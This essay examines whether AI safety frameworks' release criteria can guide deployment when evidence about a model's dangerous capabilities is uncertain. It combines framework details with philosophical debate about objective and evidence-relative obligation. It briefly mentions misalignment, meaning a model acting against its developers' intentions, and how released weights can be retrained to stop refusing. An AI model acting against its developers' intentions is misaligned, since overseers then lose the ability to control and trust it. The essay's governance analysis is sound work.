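# Can release criteria guide AI developers while the evidence is still coming in?

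## Release criteria and the decisions they are meant to settle

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. Since 2023, a growing number of them have also published policies that set out in advance which abilities would worry them and what they would do if they found one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls these policies "safety frameworks". They link levels of dangerous ability to protective measures and to decisions about the model. A framework's release criteria are the stated conditions that a model, or the protections around it, must meet before the developer makes the model available.

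Release criteria are easy to apply when the test results are clear. But developers often have to decide while results are still coming in or while they and their critics disagree about what the results mean, and sometimes before anyone has worked out what protection a more dangerous model would need. A decision-maker can then fully accept the criterion and still not know whether to release the model.

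### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. All twelve companies describe protective measures for deployment. Nine define capability levels that call for new measures, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

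A release criterion is at its core a conditional promise. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs, gave its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. An earlier primer from the same think tank, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the motive. The models of 2024 could not yet cause a catastrophe, but the next few years might bring fast and hard-to-predict change, and companies and governments wanted to prepare without slowing the technology needlessly.

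The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical in the same field if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without a human. OpenAI aims these thresholds at severe harm, which it defines as the death or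 grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A threshold like this one uses what a model can do as a proxy for how much harm its release would cause, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, and the proxy is imperfect. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. A limit on estimated risk would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two, and most developers have settled on it, though it leaves out much about how people will actually use the model.

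Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI uses two kinds, automated tests and "deep dives". The automated tests measure proxies for the capability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators assess it, and biologists run laboratory studies. Since a real attacker would try hard, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available software around it. Even so, OpenAI treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

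The "then" consists of safeguards, measures that reduce the harm a model can do. Developers vet users, monitor accounts for misuse, filter a model's inputs and outputs, and train it to refuse certain requests. They also protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without filters. Other measures, such as restricting the systems a model can reach, address the risk that it causes harm without anyone asking it to.

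OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews evidence about a model in two stages and can ask for more at either one. Staff first compile the automated test results into a report. The panel can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. Another report covers the safeguards. The panel can express confidence that they are sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more testing of them, or find them insufficient and propose something else. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

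It is less clear how binding these frameworks are. Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as voluntary when it announced a full rewrite in February. But the law has begun to impose duties related to the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for these legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

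The texts also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose version 2 dates from April 2025.

### Kinds of release

"Release" covers several different acts, starting with use inside the company. Employees use a model for real work, often on important systems, long before customers see it. OpenAI's version 2 therefore requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before any model that reaches High in cybersecurity is used internally on a large scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees, and deployment to outsiders, with a safety review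 before each move to the next stage.

A developer can also give only selected outsiders access to a model. In 2024 Anthropic planned a system of tiered access, which it still describes in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company would vet prospective partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was, and this vetting would make up for looser filters. OpenAI counts restricted access as a safeguard in its own right, reasoning that the people given access are not those who would misuse the model.

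Most people use AI models through a hosted service. The developer controls the servers, so it can monitor use, quickly tighten a filter, or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep it permanently. OpenAI says that if it plans to release a model's weights, its testers should account for this by retraining the model themselves. It also treats such a release as a new deployment that may need a new assessment, even if the model is already on the market.

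The same finding about a model's capabilities can therefore rule out one kind of release but not another. A developer that can't yet justify offering the model to the public may still have good reason to give fifty vetted security firms access.

### Criteria and rules

The criterion "a model above the threshold must not go out with basic safeguards" divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, given the facts about the model. Other criteria rank the options, for example by expected benefit minus expected harm, so they also settle which acceptable option is best. Either kind may be useless to someone who doesn't have the facts.

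A rule, as meant here, starts from something the decision-maker already has and ends in an action. An invented example is "If the model scores below 40 on the test, release it; otherwise withhold it." A manager can follow this rule with only a score sheet. Philosophers call such a principle action-guiding, meaning that a person can use it, from her own position, to work out what to do. The rule may still be a bad one, since a dangerous model might score 39. To judge the rule, one has to return to a criterion and ask how often following the rule leads to acceptable results.

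Published frameworks mix criteria and rules. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as boundaries of acceptable risk, which is the language of criteria, but it also expects them to make decisions faster and less ad hoc, which is the purpose of a rule. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is worded as a rule. Under it, Anthropic "may deploy" a model if its capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model has passed a threshold and Anthropic has added stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and carried out a follow-up assessment. But the main condition is a fact about the model that the company may not know, and "may deploy" permits a release without recommending it.

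OpenAI's test for recommending deployment is different because it depends on whether the advisory panel is *confident* in the safeguards. The panel can check that without first knowing the truth about the model. This is closer to a rule, although confidence comes in degrees and someone has to decide how much is enough. The most rule-like provision in OpenAI's version 2 covers a case where something is missing. Under its Critical thresholds, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

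A rough test of whether a framework works as a rule is whether an outsider with the text and the test results could predict the decision. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common at the most important points, including pauses in development. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores should be treated with caution, because the criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices, and because the scores rate documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues also grant that discretion may be sensible while the technology is this uncertain, but a framework doesn't settle the decisions it leaves to judgement.

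### What may still be unknown

A developer needs evidence to apply even a perfectly worded release criterion. Three kinds of evidence may be missing, and each takes different work to obtain.

Even if the threshold is clear and everyone accepts the tests, a developer may still not know whether its model has crossed the threshold, because the tests are noisy or unfinished. Developers speak of ruling out a threshold when they can show with enough confidence that a model is below it. If they can't, they may treat the model as past the threshold anyway, which is called a precautionary designation. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*).

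More testing settled that question within a month, but testing doesn't always settle such questions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with extensive non-public data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They said only that it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

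Sometimes the problem is the threshold itself, or the method for telling whether a model has reached it. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable observers could differ over "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, and version 2 still uses the word "meaningful". Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In version 3.0, this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Those could differ if, for instance, the researchers had twice the ideas but no more computing power to test them. Version 3.1 adopted the first reading. People can also disagree about which models count. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future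 models, not what it had seen in current ones.

A common measure would help, but the candidates so far are weak. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI systems may exceed human ability. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

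A British government department, quoted by Pistillo, has recommended a better standard, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. If they disagree about what an existing test should count, running it a hundred more times won't make them agree.

Even a developer that knows for certain its model has crossed a threshold might have no settled view of what protection would be enough. OpenAI's version 2 has a standard for safeguards at High but none yet for Critical, which is why it includes an instruction to halt. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across the industry similarly tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than say what the safeguards will be. How much a developer knows about the protection it needs can also differ between thresholds in the same framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by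 the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least its ASL-3 protections, a known package of measures, once a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For automated AI research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals on a public roadmap, which is closer to a research programme. Engineers can fill such gaps by building safeguards and letting people try to break them, while a sharper test of the model's capabilities would contribute rather little.

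These gaps can make one another worse. If crossing a threshold means an indefinite halt because nobody has designed the safeguards needed beyond it, a company has a stronger motive to dispute the measurement.

### The release case

An invented example isolates uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company must decide what to do with a finished model. The threshold is precise and undisputed, and the engineers know how well each package of safeguards works. The company doesn't know whether the model is above the threshold, but on the evidence so far it puts the probability at 0.10. It has three options, with the following payoffs.

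| Option | Model is below the threshold (probability 0.90) | Model is above the threshold (probability 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Release with basic safeguards | +10 | −200 |
| Release with heavy safeguards | +7 | −5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are benefits minus harms to everyone the decision affects, in arbitrary units, with withholding as the zero point. When the model is harmless, heavy safeguards lower the payoff by three units because filters block some legitimate requests and vetting puts some customers off. When the model is dangerous, they prevent most but not all of the harm. The −200 represents the damage to expect if a dangerous model is released with only basic protection.

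The company could also run one more test, which flags 90% of dangerous models (those above the threshold) and 20% of harmless ones (those below it).

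## Whether the right decision depends on the facts or on the evidence

Suppose the company in the release case has to choose today, without running the extra test. If the model is in fact below the threshold, the company would do best to release it with basic safeguards, and an adviser who knew everything would recommend that. But given the company's evidence, there is a one-in-ten chance that releasing it this way would do enormous damage. Moral philosophers have disagreed since the early twentieth century about whether the facts or the evidence determine what someone ought to do.

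### Three kinds of "ought"

The fact-relative ought is what a person ought to do given all the facts, known or not. The evidence-relative ought is what she ought to do given the evidence she has or can get. The belief-relative ought is what she ought to do given what she believes.

Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes a case in which the facts differ from both the agent's evidence and her beliefs. Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the light will go on and nothing else will happen, and she believes this. But the switch will also set off a bomb that kills twenty people. Chen ought not to flip it in the fact-relative sense, but she may in the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses. Her evidence and beliefs would also differ from each other if a notice beside the switch warned of the bomb and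 she dismissed it as a prank. Her evidence would then count against flipping the switch, while her beliefs would still allow it.

Objectivism holds that the fact-relative ought is the one that matters when someone asks what to do, while perspectivism holds that the evidence-relative ought is. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of standard. Anthropic's 2025 condition for deployment was fact-relative, and OpenAI's test of confidence in the safeguards is evidence-relative.

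The belief-relative ought has defenders too. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave up objectivism for it in the 1930s. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, lists several objections to the view that people ought to do whatever they believe is best. Any act, however vile, would be right if the person believed it was best. Someone with no beliefs about what was best would have no obligations, and there would be no point in conscientiously inquiring into what one ought to do. On this view, a developer that never tested its model, and sincerely thought it best to release it, would do nothing wrong. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, accepts the view anyway, and replies that we can still say such a person failed to do what was morally best. But the untested release would then be a bad outcome without being a breach of duty, which is hard to accept when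 so much of a safety framework consists of duties to test.

### The drug case and the miners

The most influential argument against objectivism comes from a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Spelman quotes. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can choose from three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition but won't completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. It seems obvious that she should prescribe drug A.

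Chen doesn't know the fact that would make her action wrong. Jill's case is stranger, because she knows that one of the other two drugs is better than drug A, yet she should still use neither of them.

Donald Regan and Derek Parfit devised a similar case about trapped miners. *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, by Muñoz and Spencer, uses a version in which water is coming and 100 miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuer's evidence makes these equally likely. If she blocks the shaft the miners are in, she saves everyone. If she blocks the empty shaft, they all drown. If she blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and ten miners die. Blocking a shaft at random saves 50 miners on average, while blocking neither saves 90 for certain. So she should block neither, although she knows that this isn't the best of her options.

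### The release case solved

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. In the release case, this gives:

- Release with basic safeguards: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−200) = −11
- Release with heavy safeguards: 0.90 × 7 + 0.10 × (−5) = +5.8
- Withhold: 0

Heavy safeguards, like Jill's drug A, are the best option on the evidence, even though the company can be certain that they are not the best option in fact. Basic safeguards would do better by three units if the model is below the threshold, and withholding the model would do better by five if it is above.

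| Option | Expected value | Probability that it is the best option in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Release with basic safeguards | −11 | 0.90 |
| Release with heavy safeguards | +5.8 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0.10 |

The company would be mistaken to choose whichever option is most likely to be best. That policy ignores how much the company loses when the choice is wrong, so it selects basic safeguards, which have a 90% chance of being best but the lowest expected value of the three options. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) describes this policy as an early form of the view that Zimmerman later developed.

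In its simplest form, Zimmerman's view is that obligation follows expected value on the agent's evidence. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), he distinguishes three things a person might be obliged to maximise: actual value, expected value, or what she believes to be actual value. He rejects the first and third and refines the second. According to a review of his later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, his considered position is that one ought to choose one's "best bet", which is often, though not always, the option with the highest expected value. One of his refinements is to count evidence about how good or bad the outcomes are, as well as how likely they are. A real company would need this, since it would be about as unsure of the figure of −200 as of the model's abilities.

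Perspectivism doesn't require this arithmetic. Someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would withhold the model, because heavy safeguards still lose five units if it is dangerous, and she could defend that choice from the same evidence. Kiesewetter, also a perspectivist, puts the view in terms of reasons. He thinks a fact can help determine what someone ought to do only if it is available to her. Jill can't use the fact that a particular drug is the cure, but she can use the fact that each of the two unknown drugs carries a 50% risk of killing John.

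### Jackson's argument against objectivism

Jackson never set his argument out in numbered steps. Spelman reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Jill should prescribe drug A.
2. If Jill should prescribe drug A, she is morally obligated to prescribe it.
3. So Jill is morally obligated to prescribe drug A.
4. If people were obligated to do whatever in fact has the best consequences, Jill would not be obligated to prescribe drug A, because one of the other drugs would do more good.
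5. So people are not obligated to do whatever in fact has the best consequences.

Jackson aimed this at objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best actual results. Spelman points out that it also threatens objective versions of any theory on which consequences sometimes determine the right act, as they do on most plausible theories.

Step 2 is the weak one. Suppose a better-informed colleague later tells Jill that drug B was the cure. She can truthfully reply that she should have prescribed drug B. If "should" always implied a moral obligation, Jill would have been obligated to prescribe drug A and also obligated to prescribe drug B. Spelman concedes that this defeats the argument as it stands and replaces it with one about what Jill would admit to. She might well say that she should have prescribed drug B, but she wouldn't say that she had violated a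 moral obligation by prescribing drug A. Likewise, if the company applies heavy safeguards and then finds out its model was harmless, its managers may say they should have released it with fewer restrictions, but it would be odd for them to confess to wrongdoing.

This is evidence about how people talk, and an objectivist may doubt that it settles what people's obligations are. Kiesewetter summarises a different argument from Zimmerman. A morally conscientious person doesn't knowingly violate her obligations. A morally conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe the safe drug. But if objectivism is true, Jill knows that prescribing the safe drug violates her obligations. So objectivism is false. This argument doesn't depend on how people use the word "should", and objectivists have found it harder to answer.

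### How objectivists reply

The oldest reply, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1912, separates wrongdoing from blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave an example that Kiesewetter retells. Billy comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch releases a flash of electricity next door and badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson holds that Billy ought not to have flipped the switch, so he did something wrong, but he isn't to blame because he couldn't have known what would happen.

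This reply is attractive partly because it respects Alice's position. If Alice has a right that Billy not burn her, Billy seems to have a matching obligation, and it would be strange for her right to vanish whenever he lacked evidence. *Perspectivism and Rights* presents this as a serious problem for perspectivism, but suggests that perspectivists can keep universal rights if they treat the matching obligations as ones that other considerations may override. People exposed to a dangerous model might similarly claim that its release wronged them even though the developer had tested it carefully.

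Moore's distinction helps less with Jill's case. If Billy and Chen act wrongly, it is because they don't know the fact that makes the act wrong, but Jill knows that drug A is not the best treatment and prescribes it anyway. An objectivist who calls this blameless wrongdoing has to explain why a good doctor would do wrong on purpose.

In a 2010 article, Graham granted that Jill should prescribe drug A, but called this a pragmatic "should" that reveals nothing about her moral obligations. Spelman finds this implausible. Graham argues more fully in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* that conscientious people care about avoiding wrongdoing in proportion to how wrong it is. On this view, prescribing drug A is a minor wrong, while choosing at random between the other drugs carries a 50% chance of a very grave one. A conscientious doctor will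 knowingly commit the minor wrong to avoid that risk, so Zimmerman's premise that conscientious people never knowingly violate their obligations is false.

The release case shows how close this brings Graham to his opponents. Suppose we measure how wrong an option is by how far it falls short of the best one available. Heavy safeguards fall short by 3 units if the model is harmless and 5 if it is dangerous, which averages 3.2. Withholding falls short by 9 on average and basic safeguards by 20. A company minimizing its expected wrongdoing would therefore choose heavy safeguards, as would a company following Zimmerman. The two methods always agree if wrongness is measured this way, because an option's average shortfall is a fixed number minus its expected value.

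In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), Chappell suspects that the two sides have little left to argue about. He thinks both can accept that conscientious people ultimately care about something objective that comes in degrees, and that they should decide what to do by their evidence because this gives them the best prospect of achieving it. But he objects to describing what they care about as avoiding wrongdoing. A doctor who loses access to her best drugs can no longer wrongly fail to prescribe them, so she can avoid acting wrongly more easily. A conscientious doctor would still regret the loss. Chappell concludes that she cares about how good her options are, and that avoiding wrongdoing is not the right goal.

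Another way to end the dispute is to distinguish several senses of "ought". Jill ought to prescribe drug A in the evidence-relative sense and drug B in the fact-relative sense, and there is no contradiction. Parfit and others have held such views. Zimmerman replies that someone who wonders what to do is asking a single question. If we tell her that objectively she ought to do one thing and subjectively another, she will still want to know which to choose. Whiting, in *Guided by the Truth*, and Kiesewetter, in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, grant that the word has several senses but think there is still a real disagreement about the sense people use when they deliberate. Chappell doubts that this deliberative question has one fixed answer, because people with different information will assess the same choice against different evidence. For the company, though, Zimmerman's point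 seems decisive, because it can carry out only one of its three options and would still need to know which to choose after getting a verdict for each sense of "ought".

An objectivist can also accept that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, without any special sense of "ought", and deny that this refutes objectivism. It is a fact about Jill's situation that choosing between drugs B and C would be reckless, and doctors' duty not to gamble with their patients' lives is as objective as their duty to cure them. Jill's ignorance matters only because it is part of what makes the choice reckless. The choice would be reckless even if she happened to pick the cure, since doctors who choose at random between a cure and a poison will kill patients in other, similar cases. Kiesewetter allows objectivists a related point, that a journalist may have to double-check a story before publishing it even though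 she wouldn't have to if she already knew it was true.

But he also argues that objectivists can't consistently appeal to risk in Jill's case. If the fact that drug B is the cure counts in favour of prescribing it, the risk that it isn't the cure can't sensibly count against. Even if both did count, it is difficult to see how a mere risk of death could outweigh an actual cure. Defenders of the recklessness reply answer that Jill could never weigh the two herself, because once she knew which drug was the cure, prescribing it would no longer be a gamble. An outside observer could weigh them, and might judge that the duty not to be reckless matters more. The hardest task for defenders is to show that it does. If the reply works, objectivists will recommend heavy safeguards too, but only because one of the facts they count is about what the company doesn't know.

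Philip Fox and others press a separate objection, that a standard resting on unknown facts cannot guide action at all.

### The new miners puzzle

The original miners case shows that a person should sometimes do what she knows to be wrong in the fact-relative sense. Muñoz and Spencer argue that the case has a more surprising consequence. It is tempting to think that the fact-relative ought at least has authority whenever we know what it requires. If the rescuer learned that the miners were in shaft A, and so that she ought to block shaft A, of course she should block it. But there is already something that she knows she ought to do:

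1. Either the miners are in shaft A and she fact-relatively ought to block shaft A, or they are in shaft B and she fact-relatively ought to block shaft B.
2. If someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then she ought to do the other. Someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France.
3. Blocking shaft A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking shaft B.
4. So the rescuer knows that she fact-relatively ought to block a shaft.

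She should still block neither, even though she knows for certain what she ought to do in the fact-relative sense.

The principle in step 2 has well-known counterexamples. You ought to post a letter, but it sounds wrong to infer that you ought to post it or burn it. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but perhaps he ought not to accept, because he knows he would never write it. Muñoz and Spencer think the principle survives these examples, and that their argument would work even if it had exceptions. Someone who knew where the miners were would tell the rescuer which shaft to block, and in doing so would advise her to block a shaft. Her case involves no procrastination, and the advice doesn't suggest that either shaft will do.

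The same reasoning applies to the company. It knows that, in the fact-relative sense, it ought either to release the model with basic safeguards or to withhold it, and therefore ought to reject heavy safeguards. If the model is harmless, the restrictions are pointless, and if it is dangerous, it shouldn't be on the market. Both claims are true in the release case, but heavy safeguards are still the right choice.

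Muñoz and Spencer argue against one way of saving the authority of the fact-relative ought, which is to restrict it to fully specific options. The restriction would allow "block shaft A" but exclude "block a shaft", which covers both saving all the miners and losing them all. Their counterexample is a case in which general knowledge is a good guide. An avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team doesn't know which. She must decide where to send the team first and whether to give it snowmobiles, which will save ten lives on the way down whichever cave the team visits first. She knows that she ought to send snowmobiles, and she should send them, even though she can't identify the best complete plan. The restriction would rule out this sensible conclusion as well as the bad one about the miners.

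The best principle they can find appeals to value. On this principle, sending the snowmobiles is right because it does more good whatever the team does next, while blocking a shaft is wrong because it may do more good or far less. Even this principle may fail, since they describe a leader who has nearly always picked the empty cave when she sent snowmobiles, and it seems that she should leave the snowmobiles behind.

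If Muñoz and Spencer are right, the fact-relative ought has no authority of its own over people who know only part of what it requires. This undermines the natural view that we should first do whatever we know we fact-relatively ought to do, and use our evidence only to decide the rest. It also counts against the idea that advisers should recommend what a person fact-relatively ought to do. Graham's position is less vulnerable to this argument than it looks, because his conscientious person already considers how wrong each option might be. But a developer needs to ask more than which options are right. Suppose the company could also repair a flaw in its servers, which would add one unit whatever it decided about the model. It should make the repair at once, because it knows that the repair improves every outcome.

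### When a duty is all or nothing

Jackson's case depends on a middle option that is worse than the best one but much better than the worst. Kiesewetter objects that some moral theories leave no room for such an option. According to Kantian theories, an act is right if the person could will that everyone act on the same principle. According to rule consequentialism, it is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best results. In both cases an act either meets the standard or doesn't, so no act can fall only slightly short of it.

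Zimmerman has tried to build Jackson cases for such theories. Suppose a friend is short of money, and you can't tell whether respect for him requires you to offer help or to stay out of his affairs. A compromise might be the most sensible choice. Kiesewetter answers that even if respect comes in degrees, conformity to a rule doesn't. He also doubts that one could always be unsure in the way the case requires, since Kant thought that anyone could work out what the moral law demands. Kiesewetter thinks a Kantian could still well tell Jill to prescribe the safe drug, because everyone could accept the principle of giving a patient the treatment with the best prospects. He rejects Zimmerman's argument but remains a perspectivist.

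Read literally, a capability threshold is also all or nothing, so a criterion such as "a model above the threshold must not go out with basic safeguards" allows no partial compliance. In the release case, heavy safeguards and withholding both satisfy this criterion whatever the model can do, while basic safeguards have a 10% chance of violating it. A company that cared only about complying would therefore not face a dilemma like Jackson's, because it would know that two of its options were acceptable. But the criterion would give it no reason to prefer heavy safeguards, which are worth 5.8 units, to withholding the model, which is worth nothing.

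The difficulty returns if the company adopts a second criterion of the same kind, for example that a model below the threshold must be released without restrictions that burden legitimate users. Basic safeguards now have a 10% chance of violating a criterion. Heavy safeguards and withholding each have a 90% chance, because both violate the new criterion if the model is harmless. If the company treats all violations alike and tries to avoid them, it will release the model with basic safeguards, the option with an expected value of −11. To avoid this, it has to compare violations by degree and treat releasing a dangerous model with basic safeguards as much worse than inconveniencing the users of a harmless one.

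Even with a single absolute criterion, the company must decide how large a chance of violating it to accept. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, examines theories of absolute duties that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks of breaking them. If the company accepted no risk, it could never release a model with basic safeguards while its tests left any doubt. If it accepts some risk, it needs a limit, which the words "above the threshold" don't specify.

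## Whether a standard that cannot yet be applied can guide anyone

Suppose the company in the release case has published a single instruction, "do not release a model above the threshold". Its managers want to obey it, but no one can tell which side of the threshold the new model is on. Many perspectivists think cases like this count against any standard that depends on unknown facts, because the point of a standard is to guide people. Whether they are right depends on what guidance involves.

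### Trying to follow a standard and succeeding

In *Making Morality Work* (2018), the philosopher Holly Smith distinguishes two senses in which a person can use a principle. According to Rosenqvist's review of the book, a person can use a principle in the core sense if wanting to derive a prescription from it would lead her to do so. She can use it in the extended sense if she can also do what she has derived and the principle actually prescribes it. Roughly, someone needs core usability to try to follow a principle and extended usability to succeed.

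Suppose the managers are convinced, wrongly, that the model is below the threshold. They can use the instruction in the core sense, since they infer that it doesn't forbid the release, but they release a dangerous model. If they are convinced and happen to be right, they have also used it in the extended sense. This holds even if their belief came from wishful thinking, because Smith's definition requires their beliefs to be true but doesn't require them to be well founded.

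But the managers in this case aren't convinced either way, and both of Smith's definitions require full belief. Graham (2019), in another review of *Making Morality Work*, quotes Smith accepting that people without full belief can't use the principle. Someone who is only fairly confident that opening a safe is part of her job can't use the principle "do your job" to decide whether to open it. Likewise, managers who give the model a 10% chance of being above the threshold can't use the instruction to tell whether they may release it.

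Managers who cannot yet tell whether a model is below the threshold still know that withholding it complies, since withholding never violates a ban on releasing. But if they withheld every doubtful model for this reason, they would be following a stricter instruction, "release only models that are certainly below the threshold", which nobody at the company adopted.

### Reasoning from a standard to an act

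Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, uses a more demanding definition, on which a theory correctly guides someone only if she acts on the basis of correct reasoning from the theory to the act. In his example, Jim is a utilitarian who believes he ought to give much of his wealth to charity but is too weak-willed to do it. A demon who enjoys making such people live up to their principles alters Jim's brain, and Jim intentionally donates. Jim has done what utilitarianism requires, and his belief in the theory helped cause the donation, but the theory hasn't guided him. Similarly, a company that withheld a dangerous model because of a coin toss would have complied with a release standard without being guided by it.

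Fox also requires that the person believe some consideration is a decisive reason for the act, and that she believe this for the reason the theory gives. Someone might repay a loan because she promised to, and think promises bind because God commands people to keep them. She isn't guided by Kantianism, even though Kantians would also tell her to repay the loan. A person can be correctly guided by a false theory, because "correctly" describes only her reasoning.

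Fox uses this account to argue against objectivism:

1. It is sometimes possible for a normative theory to correctly guide action.
2. If objectivism is true, this is never possible.
3. So objectivism is false.

The first premise is deliberately weak. It is true as long as people can sometimes follow a theory when they know the facts, even if they can never follow one when they don't. The managers' predicament therefore can't establish the second premise, because an objectivist can admit that a threshold sometimes fails to guide people. Fox has to show that objectivism would make guidance impossible even for a company that knew exactly what its model could do.

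Fox does this by extending objectivism to belief. If what people ought to do depends on all the facts, he thinks, so does what they ought to believe. Otherwise a doctor with misleading evidence might be required both to believe that she ought to prescribe a certain pill and not to intend to prescribe it, and she could meet both requirements only by being irrational. On an objectivist view of belief, a person may believe a claim if and only if it is true. Evidence never changes whether she may believe it, so Fox concludes that the only reason to believe a claim is its truth, and that evidence is not a reason.

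But he argues that nobody can hold a belief about what she ought to do *because* it is true. Two people could reach opposite beliefs by the same psychological process, one finding it self-evident that killing for fun is wrong and the other that it is permissible. The second person's belief is false, so he can't hold it because it is true. The first person reached her belief in the same way, so she doesn't hold hers because it is true either. So if objectivism is correct, people can never believe for the right reason that a consideration is decisive, and no theory can guide them. Perspectivists avoid the problem because they count available evidence as a reason for belief, and people can base beliefs on evidence.

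### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is hard to reject. Nate Sharadin and Rob van Someren Greve have questioned whether judging acts right or wrong can guide anyone, but Fischer (2023) argues in *Actual Guidance Is Enough* that their doubts are unwarranted. Objectivists have a particular reason to accept the premise because, as Fox points out, one of their main arguments appeals to the practice of giving advice, and it would be strange to ask for advice that could never guide anyone.

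The second premise is much weaker. Whiting grants that objectivists about action should also be objectivists about belief, but he denies that this leaves truth as the only reason for belief. Wet streets are a reason to believe that it is raining, since they support the belief and someone who infers rain from them reasons well, even if the belief would be permissible only when it is in fact raining. Fox objects that nobody could sensibly weigh "it is raining" against "the streets are wet" when deciding whether to believe it is raining, so they can't both be reasons. Whiting replies that this test would exclude too much. The fact that a pill will save Sherman's life is a reason to give it to him, and so is the fact that it will save someone's life, but weighing both would be double-counting.

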